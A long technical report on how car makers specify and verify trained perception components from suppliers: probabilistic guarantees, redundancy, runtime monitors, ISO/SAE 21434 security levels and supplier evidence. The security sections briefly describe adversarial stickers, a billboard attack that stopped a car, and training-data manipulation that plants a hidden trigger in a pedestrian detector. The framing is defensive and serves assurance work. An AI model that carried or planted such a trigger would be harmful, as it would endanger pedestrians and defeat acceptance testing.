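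All the controllers that the language model chose, including the unsafe one, kept the worker safe in 30 standard scenarios. Damera and colleagues then searched for a setting in which the neighbouring parts operated at the limits of their contracts. In that setting, the unsafe controller broke the required separation of 0.40 metres in 6 of 22 runs, coming within 0.14 metres of the worker. The controller chosen under the derived requirement stayed more than 1.4 metres away in all four of its runs. Because the search was for a bad setting, the 6 failures in 22 runs don't measure how often such a failure would occur in normal use. But thirty successes show only that the failure rate is below about 10%, at 95% confidence, so an integration test of that size could easily miss the problem.

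In a separate test, a controller turned the robot at 1.2 rad/s, faster than the localisation assumes. In all nine runs, the robot reported that it had docked when it was about 26 cm away.

The results are good evidence for telling a supplier what the neighbouring parts assume, but weaker evidence for doing so with a formula. When a third version of the task described the same limits and tolerances in ordinary language, the model again chose a controller that kept the worker safe in all 30 scenarios. The formula's clearest advantage is that engineers can recalculate the requirement when a neighbouring part changes. When Damera and colleagues doubled the permissible age of the perception reports, none of the 288 controllers in a smaller menu met the derived requirement, although 12 were still safe. The same 120 controllers met the mission-only requirement as before.

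### Guarantees that hold only most of the time

The robot's perception contract says that the distance is never overstated by more than 0.30 metres. The supplier of a trained detector can promise such a limit only with some probability, and the manufacturer then has to count two kinds of failure:

*P(failure) ≤ P(assumption does not hold) + P(assumption holds, but guarantee fails).*

Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 under the assumed conditions, and two encounters in 1,000 take place in fog, which the contract excludes. The car may then fail in up to three encounters out of 1,000, two of which the supplier's guarantee does not cover.

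Manufacturers often add a second channel, for instance a radar that can trigger the brakes without the camera. If each channel misses one object in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same object once in a million. If a tenth of the misses have a cause that affects both channels, such as spray from a truck, both miss about once in 10,000. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give the approximate formula

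*P(both miss) ≈ ρp + p²,*

where *p* is each channel's miss rate and *ρ* the correlation between their misses, which here is roughly the share with a common cause.

| Correlation *ρ* | Both channels miss, if each misses 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 1,700 |

The last row is plausible. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to recognise handwritten letters and small photographs, and found correlations between 0.57 and 0.74. Giving the two networks different architectures made almost no difference. Training them on different images reduced the correlation from 0.71 to 0.58 for letters, but also made both networks less accurate. The tasks were simple, the error rates were far higher than a car could tolerate, and Gottschalk and colleagues say that the results do not transfer directly to cameras,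 radar and lidar. The results still suggest that a manufacturer buying two camera models should ask where the training data came from as well as whether the designs differ.

Using different types of sensor protects against some causes of simultaneous failure. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), it is reasonable to assume that sensors fail independently when low sun blinds the camera, since the radar still measures distance. That assumption can fail when software freezes or delays the data before the car combines them, or when bad weather coincides with a worn or slightly displaced sensor. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) recommends channels that can each drive the car alone. These can be tested separately, but the same spray can still blind both at once.

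Proving that the two channels fail independently takes about as much data as testing them together, here roughly three million encounters. Butler and Finelli warned of the same problem for redundant software. If either channel can trigger the brakes, the second channel also adds its own false alarms.

### CUBICS: a guarantee for each situation

Average miss rates can make two channels look safer than they are, even if their misses are independent in any given weather. Suppose each channel misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and half of these misses occur in the 1% of encounters that take place in fog. Each channel then misses 5% of pedestrians in fog and 0.05% otherwise. Multiplying the average rates suggests that both channels miss the same person once in a million encounters, but they actually do so about 25 times, nearly always in fog. The manufacturer can calculate this only if it has miss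 rates for each kind of weather.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose contracts that provide such figures. Engineers divide the ODD into situations, such as rain at night. The contract's assumptions describe how likely each situation is, and it has a separate guarantee for each one. If the detector has found *r* people in a situation and missed *s*, then

*belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2), expected recall = belief + ½ · uncertainty.*

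The ½ is a neutral starting value that matters less as the evidence grows. When the estimated probability that it is raining is 80%, failing to detect a person counts as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 of a miss in dry weather. Engineers can therefore keep updating the figures with recordings from cars in use.

Herd and colleagues tested the method in August with a YOLOv12 detector and the 10,000 validation images of BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes.

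| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The total hides the poor result in fog. When Herd and colleagues combined the separate guarantees into one figure, they got the same 65.3%, but the uncertainty was 21 times as large as in the simple total (0.0017 instead of 0.00008). For other kinds of object, it was about 15 to 25 times as large. Because an uncertainty of 0.0017 is still tiny, the separate results are far more useful to a manufacturer than the improved total.

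Herd and colleagues say that fog at dawn or dusk needs more testing because it has only 22 observations. But if those observations are independent, the true recall is between about 8% and 45% at 95% confidence, so the manufacturer has good reason to exclude these conditions now.

With less evidence, the estimate depends more on the starting value. The data contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it, yet the formula gives an expected recall of 33%. The two companies should therefore agree on the starting value. They also have to label the situations correctly, because clear-day results mislabeled as "fog" make the detector look better in fog than it is. Herd and colleagues have so far applied CUBICS only to single components and leave combining the contracts of several components to future work.

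### Monitors that check the assumptions

A guarantee for clear weather helps only if the car knows when the weather is not clear. A runtime monitor is software that checks such assumptions while the car is driving. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three types:

- **ODD monitors** compare measurements such as position or weather with the specified operating conditions.
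- **Out-of-distribution monitors** look for images unlike the training images, for example unusually bright ones.
- **Out-of-model-scope monitors** look for signs of an error in the model's output or internal values.

Dario and colleagues tried a simple version of each monitor on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The model was wrong on 20% of 2,212 test images. Together the monitors caught about half of these errors, but they also rejected many images that the model had got right, amounting to 31% of the test set. They rejected 41% of the images in total, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The model was still wrong on 18% of the images the monitors accepted. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many images for use in safety-critical systems.

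A monitor can also share a weakness with the model it checks. When Dario and colleagues added strong noise to the images, the model failed on 82% of them. The monitor that relied on the model's internal values caught only 6% of these errors, compared with 20% of the errors on the original images. The out-of-distribution monitor, which uses only the image, rejected every noisy image.

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) reports better results with a monitor that checks a pedestrian detector's output against a fixed rule. The detector must give any pedestrian within 30 metres a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 simulated drives with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden people, the detector broke this rule 31 times without giving a warning, and the monitor caught 29 of those cases. In the other two, the detector had confidently classified the pedestrian as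 something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled "statue". Engineers can check this in a simulator, but a car on the road has no record of which objects are really pedestrians. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) derives what a perception network must achieve from the rest of the system, but notes a similar difficulty: the result is hard to monitor because the vehicle's only information about its true state comes from the network's estimates.

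### Requirements on the monitor itself

A monitor can miss a violation or report one that has not happened, so it needs a limit on the rate of each error. Yang and Wang's monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary drives, but they calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%. It detected violations in 29 of 31 cases, which is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 79% to 99%.

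The manufacturer can derive both limits from the contracts. In the earlier example, fog added up to two failures per 1,000 encounters. A monitor that recognises 95% of these foggy encounters, and makes the car respond safely, reduces the two failures to 0.1. If the monitor also raises a false alarm in 1% of encounters without fog, it produces about ten false alarms per 1,000 encounters, so roughly five out of six alarms are false. If the car switches automatic braking off at each alarm, it has no automatic braking in about 12 encounters per 1,000, although the detector is doubtful in only about two of them.

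The requirement therefore has to specify how the car must respond and how quickly. One common design, which Salako and Muhammad use as their reference, has a main channel that proposes each driving action, a checker that accepts or rejects it, and a simpler fallback that brings the car to a low-risk state. The fallback needs its own contract because it takes over in the conditions the main channel cannot handle. The response can also be gradual. According to *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), ODD monitoring can detect an approaching limit and restrict the vehicle before its performance becomes unsafe, for instance by slowing it as fog thickens.

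Someone also has to test the monitor. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) stress in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception* that designing a monitor rigorously depends on data from outside the operational domain. A manufacturer that excludes fog from the operational domain therefore still has to decide who will collect foggy images for the monitor and who will pay for them.

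## Specifying security as well as safety

A manufacturer that excludes fog from a function's operating conditions can estimate how often its cars will drive into fog anyway, but it has no similar estimate for attacks. The tests described so far draw their cases from ordinary traffic, so their error rates apply only to situations that arise by chance. An attacker looks for a situation that the model gets wrong and then creates it.

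### Why a low error rate does not show security

Suppose a model misses one stop sign in 100,000, and 5,000 cars with this model pass the same stop sign every day. On average, one car misses the sign every 20 days. If somebody alters the sign in a way the model cannot handle, all 5,000 may miss it on the same day, even though the model's error rate on ordinary signs is still one in 100,000.

More testing of the same kind does little to prevent this. If one in a million sticker patterns would hide the sign from the model, a tester who tries 1,000 patterns at random has a 0.1% chance of finding one. An attacker needs only one such pattern and can search for it systematically. Tests with frost or blur do not replace tests against deliberate attacks, because frost and blur are not designed to deceive a particular model.

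The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles EU Coordinated Risk Assessment* (2026), written by EU member states with the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists several published demonstrations of attacks on vehicle AI. In 2018, researchers misled sign-recognition models with inconspicuous black-and-white stickers. In 2020, others briefly showed a road sign in a digital billboard advertisement, which caused a driver-assistance system to stop a car in the middle of the road. The group had no record of a real attack aimed directly at a car's onboard AI, but notes that one would be hard to prove. The demonstrations therefore show that such attacks are possible, but they can't be used to estimate how often attacks will happen.

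### How ISO/SAE 21434 divides the work

Engineers who follow ISO/SAE 21434 have no attack frequency to work with, so they rate how feasible each attack is. They begin with a threat analysis and risk assessment, in which they trace each threat to the harm it could cause and identify the steps an attacker would have to take. They write cybersecurity goals, the counterpart of safety goals, for the risks they want to reduce, and derive requirements from those goals. They can also accept a risk and record the reasons in a cybersecurity claim. For example, a manufacturer might accept the risk that altered stop signs pose to a driver-assistance product, because the driver can still read the signs.

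The customer and supplier each write a plan for their own security activities, and they divide responsibilities in a cybersecurity interface agreement. VDA's *Automotive Cyber Security* (2021) contains a template for this agreement. The template assigns roles for each document, much as a development interface agreement does.

| Step | Example for the pedestrian camera | Division of work in the template |
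|---|---|---|
| Threat analysis | An attacker replaces the trained model over the car's mobile connection, and the car stops braking for pedestrians | The manufacturer is responsible; the Tier 1 checks the result against a generic analysis of its own product |
| Cybersecurity goal | Nobody can change the model without authorisation | As above |
| Cybersecurity concept | The camera accepts only signed model files, and a gateway filters messages from outside the car | The manufacturer assigns requirements to components; the Tier 1 checks them |
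| Cybersecurity case | The argument, with evidence, that the camera's remaining risk is not unreasonable | The supplier writes it |
| Vulnerability analysis | Engineers examine a newly reported way to bypass the signature check | Both companies take part |

The supplier's check is useful because the manufacturer may not know, for example, that the camera has a service connection. For most documents, the supplier sends a short version and shows the full one on site. The template follows the standard's general list of documents, so the companies need to add rows for training data and model weights.

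*Yours Mine and Ours*, by the automated-vehicle developer Motional, explains that the standard requires such agreements between customers and suppliers along the supply chain. The Tier 1 therefore needs one with the company that trained the model. The chip maker NXP objects that the agreements add little for components developed out of context, because customer and supplier do not work together during development. That is a fair point about design work on a general-purpose chip, but a manufacturer that buys a finished model still needs a written agreement on who will report a weakness discovered three years later.

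Security evidence can also become outdated while the product stays the same. ISO/SAE warns companies reusing a component that attack techniques may have improved since it was developed. If the traffic and the camera stay the same, an unchanged detector's measured recall remains valid, but the result of a security test it passed may not.

### CAL and TAF

A customer can use a cybersecurity assurance level (CAL) to tell a supplier how thoroughly to work, and targeted attack feasibility (TAF) to specify how hard an attack should be.

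Engineers assign a cybersecurity assurance level (CAL) to each cybersecurity goal. *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2025) bases the CAL on the impact of the threat and the attack vector, for example whether the attacker needs physical access to the car. The requirements derived from the goal inherit its CAL, and the supplier develops each component to the highest CAL among its requirements. Because these factors are stable, a newly discovered attack does not normally change the CAL.

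TAF is the attack feasibility that should remain once the security controls are in place. Lightman's *Overview of PAS 8475* gives the example of a customer whose gateway already protects a supplier's component. The customer asks for TAF 1 on the component's communication path, meaning the supplier's controls must reduce the feasibility of an attack to medium. TAF lets the customer state this requirement without revealing the design of the rest of the system, and the supplier can choose its own controls.

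Applied to the pedestrian camera, the two requirements could look like this:

| | CAL | TAF |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The camera shall load a model file only if its signature is valid. The supplier shall develop this check to CAL3. | With the camera's controls in place, replacing the model through the in-vehicle network shall have at most medium feasibility (TAF 1). |
| Evidence | Reviews, tests and an independent assessment | A feasibility rating, with the results of attempted attacks |
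| What it leaves open | How hard the check is to defeat | How carefully the supplier developed the controls |

For CAL3, Wooderson proposes an assessor who is independent of the developers' department in management, resources and release authority. For CAL2, the assessor would only need to belong to a different team and report to a different superior. CAL1 would require no assessment.

The TAF requirement is adequate only while the gateway is in place. If the manufacturer removes the gateway from a cheaper version of the car, medium attack feasibility at the camera may no longer be low enough. A new attack technique can also raise the feasibility from medium to high even if the camera hasn't changed, so the contract should specify who must respond and who pays.

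An annex to the 2021 standard ISO/SAE 21434 describes four CALs. The draft of ISO/SAE PAS 8475 reduces them to three, which Lightman calls basic, intermediate and advanced. CAL3 is therefore the second-highest level in ISO/SAE 21434 but the highest in the draft, so a contract has to name the document as well as the level. TAF is new in the draft and appears only in an informative annex, so a supplier has to meet a TAF only if the contract requires it.

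Wooderson expected publication in the first quarter of 2026, but ISO was still circulating a draft in July and had apparently not published the final document by December. The draft also needs additions for trained models. Its examples of verification include penetration tests, random malformed inputs and analysis of program code, but not checks of training data or searches for adversarial images. Wooderson suggests separate CAL profiles for each level of the supply chain, and a model supplier's profile would need to include those checks and searches.

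### Requirements particular to trained models

An engineer can check some security requirements for a trained model and get a definite answer. The only practical way to test others is to have skilled people try to attack the model. The example requirements here are made up.

| Subject | Example requirement | What the companies can check fully | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of training data | The supplier records who made and labelled each image, and when | Whether every image has a record | Whether the records are true |
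| Integrity of training data | Every file used in training matches the approved version | Whether anyone changed a file after approval | Whether someone planted a harmful image before approval |
| Protection of the weights | Only named staff can change the weights, and the camera stores them encrypted | Access lists and settings | Whether an intruder can get around them |
| Signed updates | The camera rejects every model file without a valid signature | Whether it rejects an agreed set of unsigned, altered and withdrawn files | Whether an attacker can bypass the check or steal the signing key |
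| Robustness to chosen inputs | No alteration within agreed limits hides a stop sign | Very little | Whether a better attack exists |
| Disclosure of vulnerabilities | The supplier reports a confirmed vulnerability within five working days | Whether its reports arrived on time | Whether it kept one to itself |

To check the integrity of training data, a program calculates a fingerprint for each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one label. The companies store the fingerprints when they approve the data, then recalculate and compare them before training. A match shows that nobody has changed the files since approval, but not that the files were harmless when approved.

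Manipulated training can give a model a hidden trigger, such as a symbol that makes the model fail to detect anyone wearing it. The NIS Cooperation Group counts this kind of manipulation by a hostile state among its top risks. An acceptance test with 470 pedestrians from ordinary traffic will almost certainly not contain the symbol, so the manipulated model passes as easily as one without the trigger.

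An independent test house could repeat the training with the approved data and compare the resulting weights with the delivered ones. If the weights match, nobody altered the model after training. The supplier would have to keep the data, the training program and every random choice made during training. ISO/SAE already recommends that companies be able to reproduce their development environment until security support ends, though for the purpose of fixing problems. The comparison is expensive and will not reveal a trigger that was already in the approved data.

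**Weights and updates.** BSI's code of practice *Connected automotive ecosystems* (PAS 11281, first edition, 2018) explains why the checksums common in safety systems are not enough for security. A checksum detects accidental damage to a file, but an attacker who knows the method can change the file and recalculate the checksum. A digital signature prevents this because only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid one. The program that checks signatures is ordinary software with a complete specification, so engineers can verify it much more thoroughly than the model. A valid signature shows who approved the file but doesn't show that the model is safe.

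Keeping the weights secret makes it harder to develop an attack against the model, but every car sold contains a copy of the model, and some customers may manage to extract it. The 2018 code recommends protecting software against analysis and cites the principle that a secure design should not depend on secrecy. Testers should therefore attack the model with full access to its weights, even if the supplier encrypts them in the car.

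**Chosen inputs.** A requirement that nobody shall be able to deceive the model is as impossible to meet as one to detect every pedestrian. The companies can agree on a limited version:

*A team with a copy of the model and 20 working days shall find no alteration covering up to 10% of a stop sign that makes the car miss the sign in more than one approach in ten.*

The specification for an attack test states what the attackers know, how long they have, what they may change and what counts as success. The statistics from the acceptance tests do not apply to the result of an attack test, because the attackers do not choose their attempts at random. If 300 attacks fail, the companies know only that this team did not succeed with its methods in the time it had. Engineers can sometimes prove that no sufficiently small change to a particular image will alter the model's answer. Such a proof covers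 only that image and that type of change, so it does not cover a sticker, which can change part of the image completely.

**Vulnerabilities.** The law firm Osborne Clarke's article *Cybersecurity in the connected and autonomous vehicle supply chain* (2026) recommends contract terms on disclosing vulnerabilities, reporting incidents, and rights to audit or test the supplier. For a trained model, the companies must first agree on what a vulnerability is. ISO/SAE defines it as a weakness that an attacker can exploit, and a weakness can be any characteristic that leads to undesirable behaviour. A detector's poor recall for people carrying large boards is therefore a vulnerability if someone could exploit it. Reporting every misread image would make the important cases hard to find, so the contract needs a reporting threshold, such as any physical alteration that reliably causes a dangerous error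 over repeated vehicle approaches.

### Where safety and security conflict

Safety and security depend closely on each other. BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2026), the current edition of PAS 11281, published in April, gives recommendations for managing security risks that could compromise safety. According to BSI, security specialists usually identify threats, vulnerabilities and possible remedies, while safety specialists assess the consequences and manage the safety risk. Either group can also discover something the other needs to know, and safety engineers may be the first to find a problem. The document's scope explicitly includes computer vision that reads road signs, so an altered sign concerns both groups.

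Safety arguments often depend on unstated assumptions about security. A camera and a radar may rarely miss the same pedestrian in ordinary traffic, but an attacker who can reach both through the same network can make them fail together. The 2018 edition of the code therefore advises engineers to account for the additional points of attack when calculating the benefit of redundant systems.

Safety and security can also require opposite things. BSI gave the example in 2018 of an electronic lock that stays shut when it fails, which keeps intruders out but traps people inside during a fire. The pedestrian camera has a similar problem if it finds an invalid signature on its model file when the car starts. Loading the file could put an attacker's model in control, but refusing it could leave the car without automatic braking. The 2018 code recommends that systems be able to return to a known good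 state after a failed update, so the camera should keep the previous approved model. It must also refuse versions that the supplier has withdrawn, or an attacker could reinstall an old model with a known weakness.

Runtime monitors create another conflict between safety and security. A monitor that switches off braking when an image looks unusual protects against errors caused by fog, but it also gives an attacker an easy way to disable braking. The manufacturer can require the car to slow down and rely on radar instead, but an attacker could then slow traffic deliberately. BSI's 2018 edition describes the same difficulty with cars that call the emergency services automatically. A low threshold for calling helps after a crash but makes it easier to flood the service with false calls, and blocking suspicious callers may block a real one.

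Security checks also take time. If the brake controller needs 20 milliseconds to verify each message from the camera, a car at 50 km/h travels another 28 centimetres before it brakes. Safety engineers have to include this distance in their calculation. The 2018 code accepts that authenticating messages on a fast internal network may be technically impossible, but it allows the manufacturer to leave authentication out only if it can show that no outsider or untrusted component can reach that network.

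Finally, the list of known weaknesses that a supplier must disclose under ISO/PAS 8800 would also be very useful to an attacker. The supplier can restrict who sees the details, but must share them with the people responsible for the vehicle's safety. The 2018 edition asks companies to ensure that secrecy does not compromise safety and states that security must not dilute safety requirements. Putting safety first is a good default for a single car, but it does not settle cases such as the emergency calls, where more safety for one car can mean less for everyone else.

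### What regulators expect of the manufacturer

UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to operate a cybersecurity management system for the whole life of the vehicle and to manage security risks across their supply chains. They cannot sell new vehicles in the EU without approval under the regulation. Stroud writes in *PAS 11281* that this has applied to all new vehicles since July 2024. Stroud works for Adelard, whose staff wrote the 2018 code, and recommends the code as a complement to ISO/SAE 21434, which does not prescribe specific security controls. A proposed guide to interpreting the regulation also mentions the code as a way to consider how safety and security interact.

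The regulation places these duties on the manufacturer, which therefore has to pass them on to suppliers by contract. The 2018 code recommends putting security requirements into purchase contracts and having suppliers pass them on to their own suppliers. A supplier may also have direct duties. According to the NIS Cooperation Group, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act exempts vehicles that Regulation No. 155 covers, but not components sold separately, unless they are spare parts. Separately sold components can include software for use in a car.

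The European Commission's *Toolbox to improve ICT supply chain security* (2026) accompanies the EU's risk assessment for connected and automated vehicles. National experts identified 107 risks and rated 14 of them as top risks, meaning they have a critical impact and at least medium likelihood. These ratings are expert judgements, not measured frequencies. For the systems that interpret sensor data and make driving decisions, the top risks are deceptive inputs, manipulation during training, and intrusion through another part of the car.

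The NIS Cooperation Group concludes that vehicle approval, which regulators created mainly for traffic safety, does not sufficiently protect against suppliers that a government could pressure into adding hidden functions. Such a supplier already has legitimate access to the car and can deliver a harmful change as a normal update, which the camera would accept because the signature is genuine.

A manufacturer can reduce this risk by requiring its own signature on every update as well as the supplier's, so that no new model reaches a car before the manufacturer has tested it. This stops the supplier from suddenly changing the model, but not from hiding a trigger that the tests fail to activate. The assessment, which is not legally binding, therefore recommends reducing dependence on high-risk suppliers, especially for driving decisions, communication and vehicle controls that can receive remote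 updates. For these components, a manufacturer has to decide whether it trusts the supplier before it compares recall figures.

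## The evidence a supplier hands over, and who answers for failures

A manufacturer that trusts a supplier still needs evidence for its assurance case. Suppliers tend to deliver certificates, test reports and general assurances of safety together, although each supports a different claim.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | "We developed the detector in line with ISO 21448." | Procedures, project records, an outside audit | The detector may miss too many people |
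| Performance | "The detector finds more than 91% of pedestrians on city streets by day." | A test report that names the software version, the conditions, the counting rule and the confidence level | The car may drive in other conditions or need a better detector |
| Risk | "The remaining risk in this car is acceptable." | The car's hazard analysis, evidence for every part, tests of the whole car and a limit on acceptable risk | An assumption about traffic, the driver or another part may be false |

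A good process makes some mistakes, such as training on the test images, less likely. This makes a test report more believable, but the process cannot replace the report.

The supplier cannot make the risk claim alone. Suppose its detector misses one person in 1,000 when the car has to brake. If an attentive driver brakes in time in 95% of those misses, a million encounters that require braking lead to 50 collisions, compared with 1,000 in a driverless car with no other sensor. The supplier does not control the driver, the radar or the brakes, and it has no authority to decide how many collisions are acceptable. It can only make a conditional claim, such as that the detector is good enough for a car with certain brakes and an attentive driver.

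### How AMLAS connects the supplier's argument to the car's

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a six-stage method for building the argument about a learned component. The team behind SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian-braking system, followed it and produced all 34 documents it calls for. AMLAS does not divide the work between companies, so the last column is a suggested division for a purchased detector.

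| Stage | What the argument has to show | Evidence in SMIRK | Who would provide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which of the car's safety requirements fall on the component | Hazard analysis; brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent | Manufacturer |
| 2. Requirements | The model's requirements follow from those of the component | Six performance and four robustness requirements, which reviewers from the partner organisations inspected | Both |
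| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Data requirements, a log of how the team generated the images, automatic checks | Supplier |
| 4. Learning | The developers chose a suitable model and it passes their own test | Development log, internal test results | Supplier |
| 5. Verification | The model passes on data that played no part in development | Tests by engineers from a company that had not developed the model | Supplier or test house |
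| 6. Deployment | The requirements still hold once the model is part of the system | Simulated drives, a log of known errors | Manufacturer, with the supplier's help |

The argument begins with the claim that the component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it. Hawkins and colleagues explicitly assume that those requirements are correct, and leave the justification to the safety case for the whole system. The acceptable level of risk must also come from that safety case. Even a supplier that does its part perfectly therefore depends on an assumption that only the manufacturer can support.

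In the manufacturer's assurance case, the supplier's main claim becomes one supporting claim beside those for the radar, the brakes and the driver. Hawkins and colleagues advise engineers to consider other safeguards like these before allocating requirements, because a second sensor or a human fallback can reduce what the model has to achieve. If the manufacturer later removes the radar, the supplier's documents may all still be correct, but they no longer support the claim about the car.

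### What the SMIRK test results show

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* reports the results in enough detail for an outsider to check them. In SMIRK, a radar first reports an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A trained detector then decides whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. A second trained model, the anomaly detector, rejects objects that do not resemble the training images, so that the car does not brake for a traffic cone. The independent testers used about 209,000 images and obtained these results:

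| Requirement | Detector alone | With the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a pedestrian in at least 93% of images, within 80 metres | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses at most 7%, within 50 metres | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false positives per image, within 80 metres | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| At most one miss in five consecutive images, in 99% of sequences | 99.87% | 97.7% |

The complete component passed 97.7% of sequences, less than the required 99%, yet the testers concluded that it meets all its requirements. The paper's results table lists a failure limit of 3%, whereas the requirement sets it at 1%. One of the two numbers is presumably a slip. A buyer should compare results with the requirement it signed, not with the limit printed beside them.

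The anomaly detector also has a weakness that is not visible in the averages. It removed 307 false positives within 80 metres but wrongly rejected 2,762 images of real pedestrians, about nine for each false positive removed. The test images show three figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Of the wrongly rejected images, 2,546 show the construction worker, all within 50 metres. Since each figure appears about equally often, the component misses him in roughly 9% of the images at that distance, more than the permitted 7%. The testers checked the requirements separately only for children, whom they considered the most difficult group.

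SMIRK's rules make such an error worse, because once the anomaly detector rejects an object, that object stays rejected. One wrong decision could therefore prevent automatic braking for that person entirely. As in other driver-assistance systems, the driver can still brake after a miss, which is a reason to accept some additional misses.

The team then tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians and 13 with simple shapes, and repeated them with small random changes. SMIRK never braked for a shape. It braked in all 25 original encounters with pedestrians, only four of which involved the construction worker.

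The car still hit a pedestrian in two of the 25. In one, it slowed from 40 to 11 km/h before the collision. In the other, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and it hit her at almost its initial speed of 58 km/h. Braking as hard as in the first collision would have slowed the car to about 42 km/h, so the short distance does not fully explain the impact speed. The radar may have reported her late. The test would not reveal this because it measures the detector's delay from the radar's first report. By that measure, the detector responded without delay in both collisions.

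The SMIRK team warns against using the system in a real vehicle, but the published case is still a good model for what a buyer can ask for because it includes detailed tables. The problems with the 99% limit and the construction worker are visible only in those tables, and a supplier's summary saying "all requirements met" would have hidden them.

### Reading Mobileye's certificate

On 22 October 2026, the testing company TÜV SÜD issued Mobileye a certificate for automatic emergency braking. Gasgoo's *Mobileye Receives TÜV SÜD's First AEB Development and Testing Certificate* (2026) reports that an independent audit found that Mobileye's development process for this function complies with ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard. The audit covered how Mobileye identifies, assesses and reduces risks, including those from the limits of sensors and perception. According to Mobileye's chief safety officer,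 Almog Shany, the audit examined whether processes are reproducible, risk assessment is systematic and responsibilities are clear.

Gasgoo's article and 全球TMT's *Mobileye获TÜV南德首张AEB检验证书* (2026), a Chinese news report, both describe an audit of the process by TÜV SÜD. The word "testing" in Gasgoo's headline could suggest instead that TÜV SÜD tested how well a car brakes.

A buyer may infer that outside auditors examined how Mobileye develops the function and found that its process meets the standard. The buyer can then reasonably expect Mobileye to have the hazard analyses and test plans the buyer will want to see. But the certificate does not show how many pedestrians the system misses, or how it performs behind the buyer's windscreen and with the buyer's brakes. Neither report gives an error rate, a chip or software version, or an expiry date. An ISO 21448 certificate also does not cover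 malfunctions or attacks.

The buyer should therefore ask for the certificate's exact scope and the audit report. It should also ask which projects the auditors sampled, what problems they found and whether Mobileye has corrected them.

Other Mobileye documents show how much the wording matters. The title of one Mobileye web page says that TÜV SÜD "certifies" its approach to safety for driverless vehicles, but the text describes a "recommendation". S&P Global's *TÜV SÜD issues formal recommendation for Mobileye safety management system* dates the recommendation to March 2026 and says it concerns the safety management system. For general quality management, IQC's *Certificate No. I28914* confirms an outside audit against ISO 9001 and is valid until April 2027. Mobileye's *IATF 16949* is the company's own declaration, based on internal audits, that it complies with the car industry's quality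 standard. All four documents concern the way the company works, and none gives a recall figure.

### Assessing the process in more detail

Car manufacturers have long assessed their software suppliers with Automotive SPICE, a scheme for rating how capably a company carries out processes such as testing. Li, Ramesh and Upadhyay (2023) found it insufficient for machine learning, and their guideline, *DL-SPICE*, adds a phase for managing data. They wrote it for USCAR, the joint research company of Ford, General Motors and Stellantis. Version 4.0 of Automotive SPICE, published later in 2023, added processes for machine learning and its data, so their criticism applies to the older version.

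DL-SPICE is closer to a list of items for the supplier to deliver than to a rating scheme. Li and colleagues say that suppliers of learned components follow no common guidelines, which makes it hard for manufacturers to validate and accept their products. They propose a template in which the supplier describes the component, its data, the model and the tests.

The supplier must state its assumptions about the size, colour and shape of objects in the images, and measure how glare, shadows and snow affect the output. It should include examples likely to fool the model, such as banners with pictures of people. If the component cannot compensate for a dirty lens, the supplier must say so. The manufacturer provides the requirements and describes the vehicle function that will use the output. It may also provide sample test data with the expected answers, and the supplier should then share any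 other data behind its results.

The guideline's template gives the manufacturer much more to work with than a process rating, but the guideline is not a standard, and a completed template can still describe a poor detector. One example requires a camera system to detect vehicles up to 100 metres away "under all weather conditions". It limits blur and image noise, but any limit on the share of vehicles the system may miss has to come from the performance requirements elsewhere in the template.

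### What can stay secret

Li and colleagues want suppliers to disclose details of the model's architecture and data. Suppliers have good reasons to withhold some of these details, since a competitor could learn from them and a customer might use them to build its own detector. Concern about liability also discourages disclosure. The SMIRK team found its industry partners highly reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, even for a system that exists only in a simulator. The team largely removed the record of who had contributed what, and says legal discussions can completely stall a research project.

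The companies can often resolve the conflict by separating what the manufacturer needs to know from what it would like to know. To check whether the evidence applies to its car, the manufacturer needs the known weaknesses, the results for each test encounter and a description of the training data, including the countries, cameras and groups of people it covers. It rarely needs the training program or the weights.

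For the remaining material, several compromises are possible:

- **A sealed model.** The supplier delivers a model that the manufacturer can run on its own images but cannot open. This works well for performance claims but reveals nothing about how the supplier chose its data.
- **An independent assessor.** The assessor reads the confidential records and answers questions the companies have agreed on. The manufacturer should write some of those questions itself, because a general verdict of "compliant" would be little better than a certificate.
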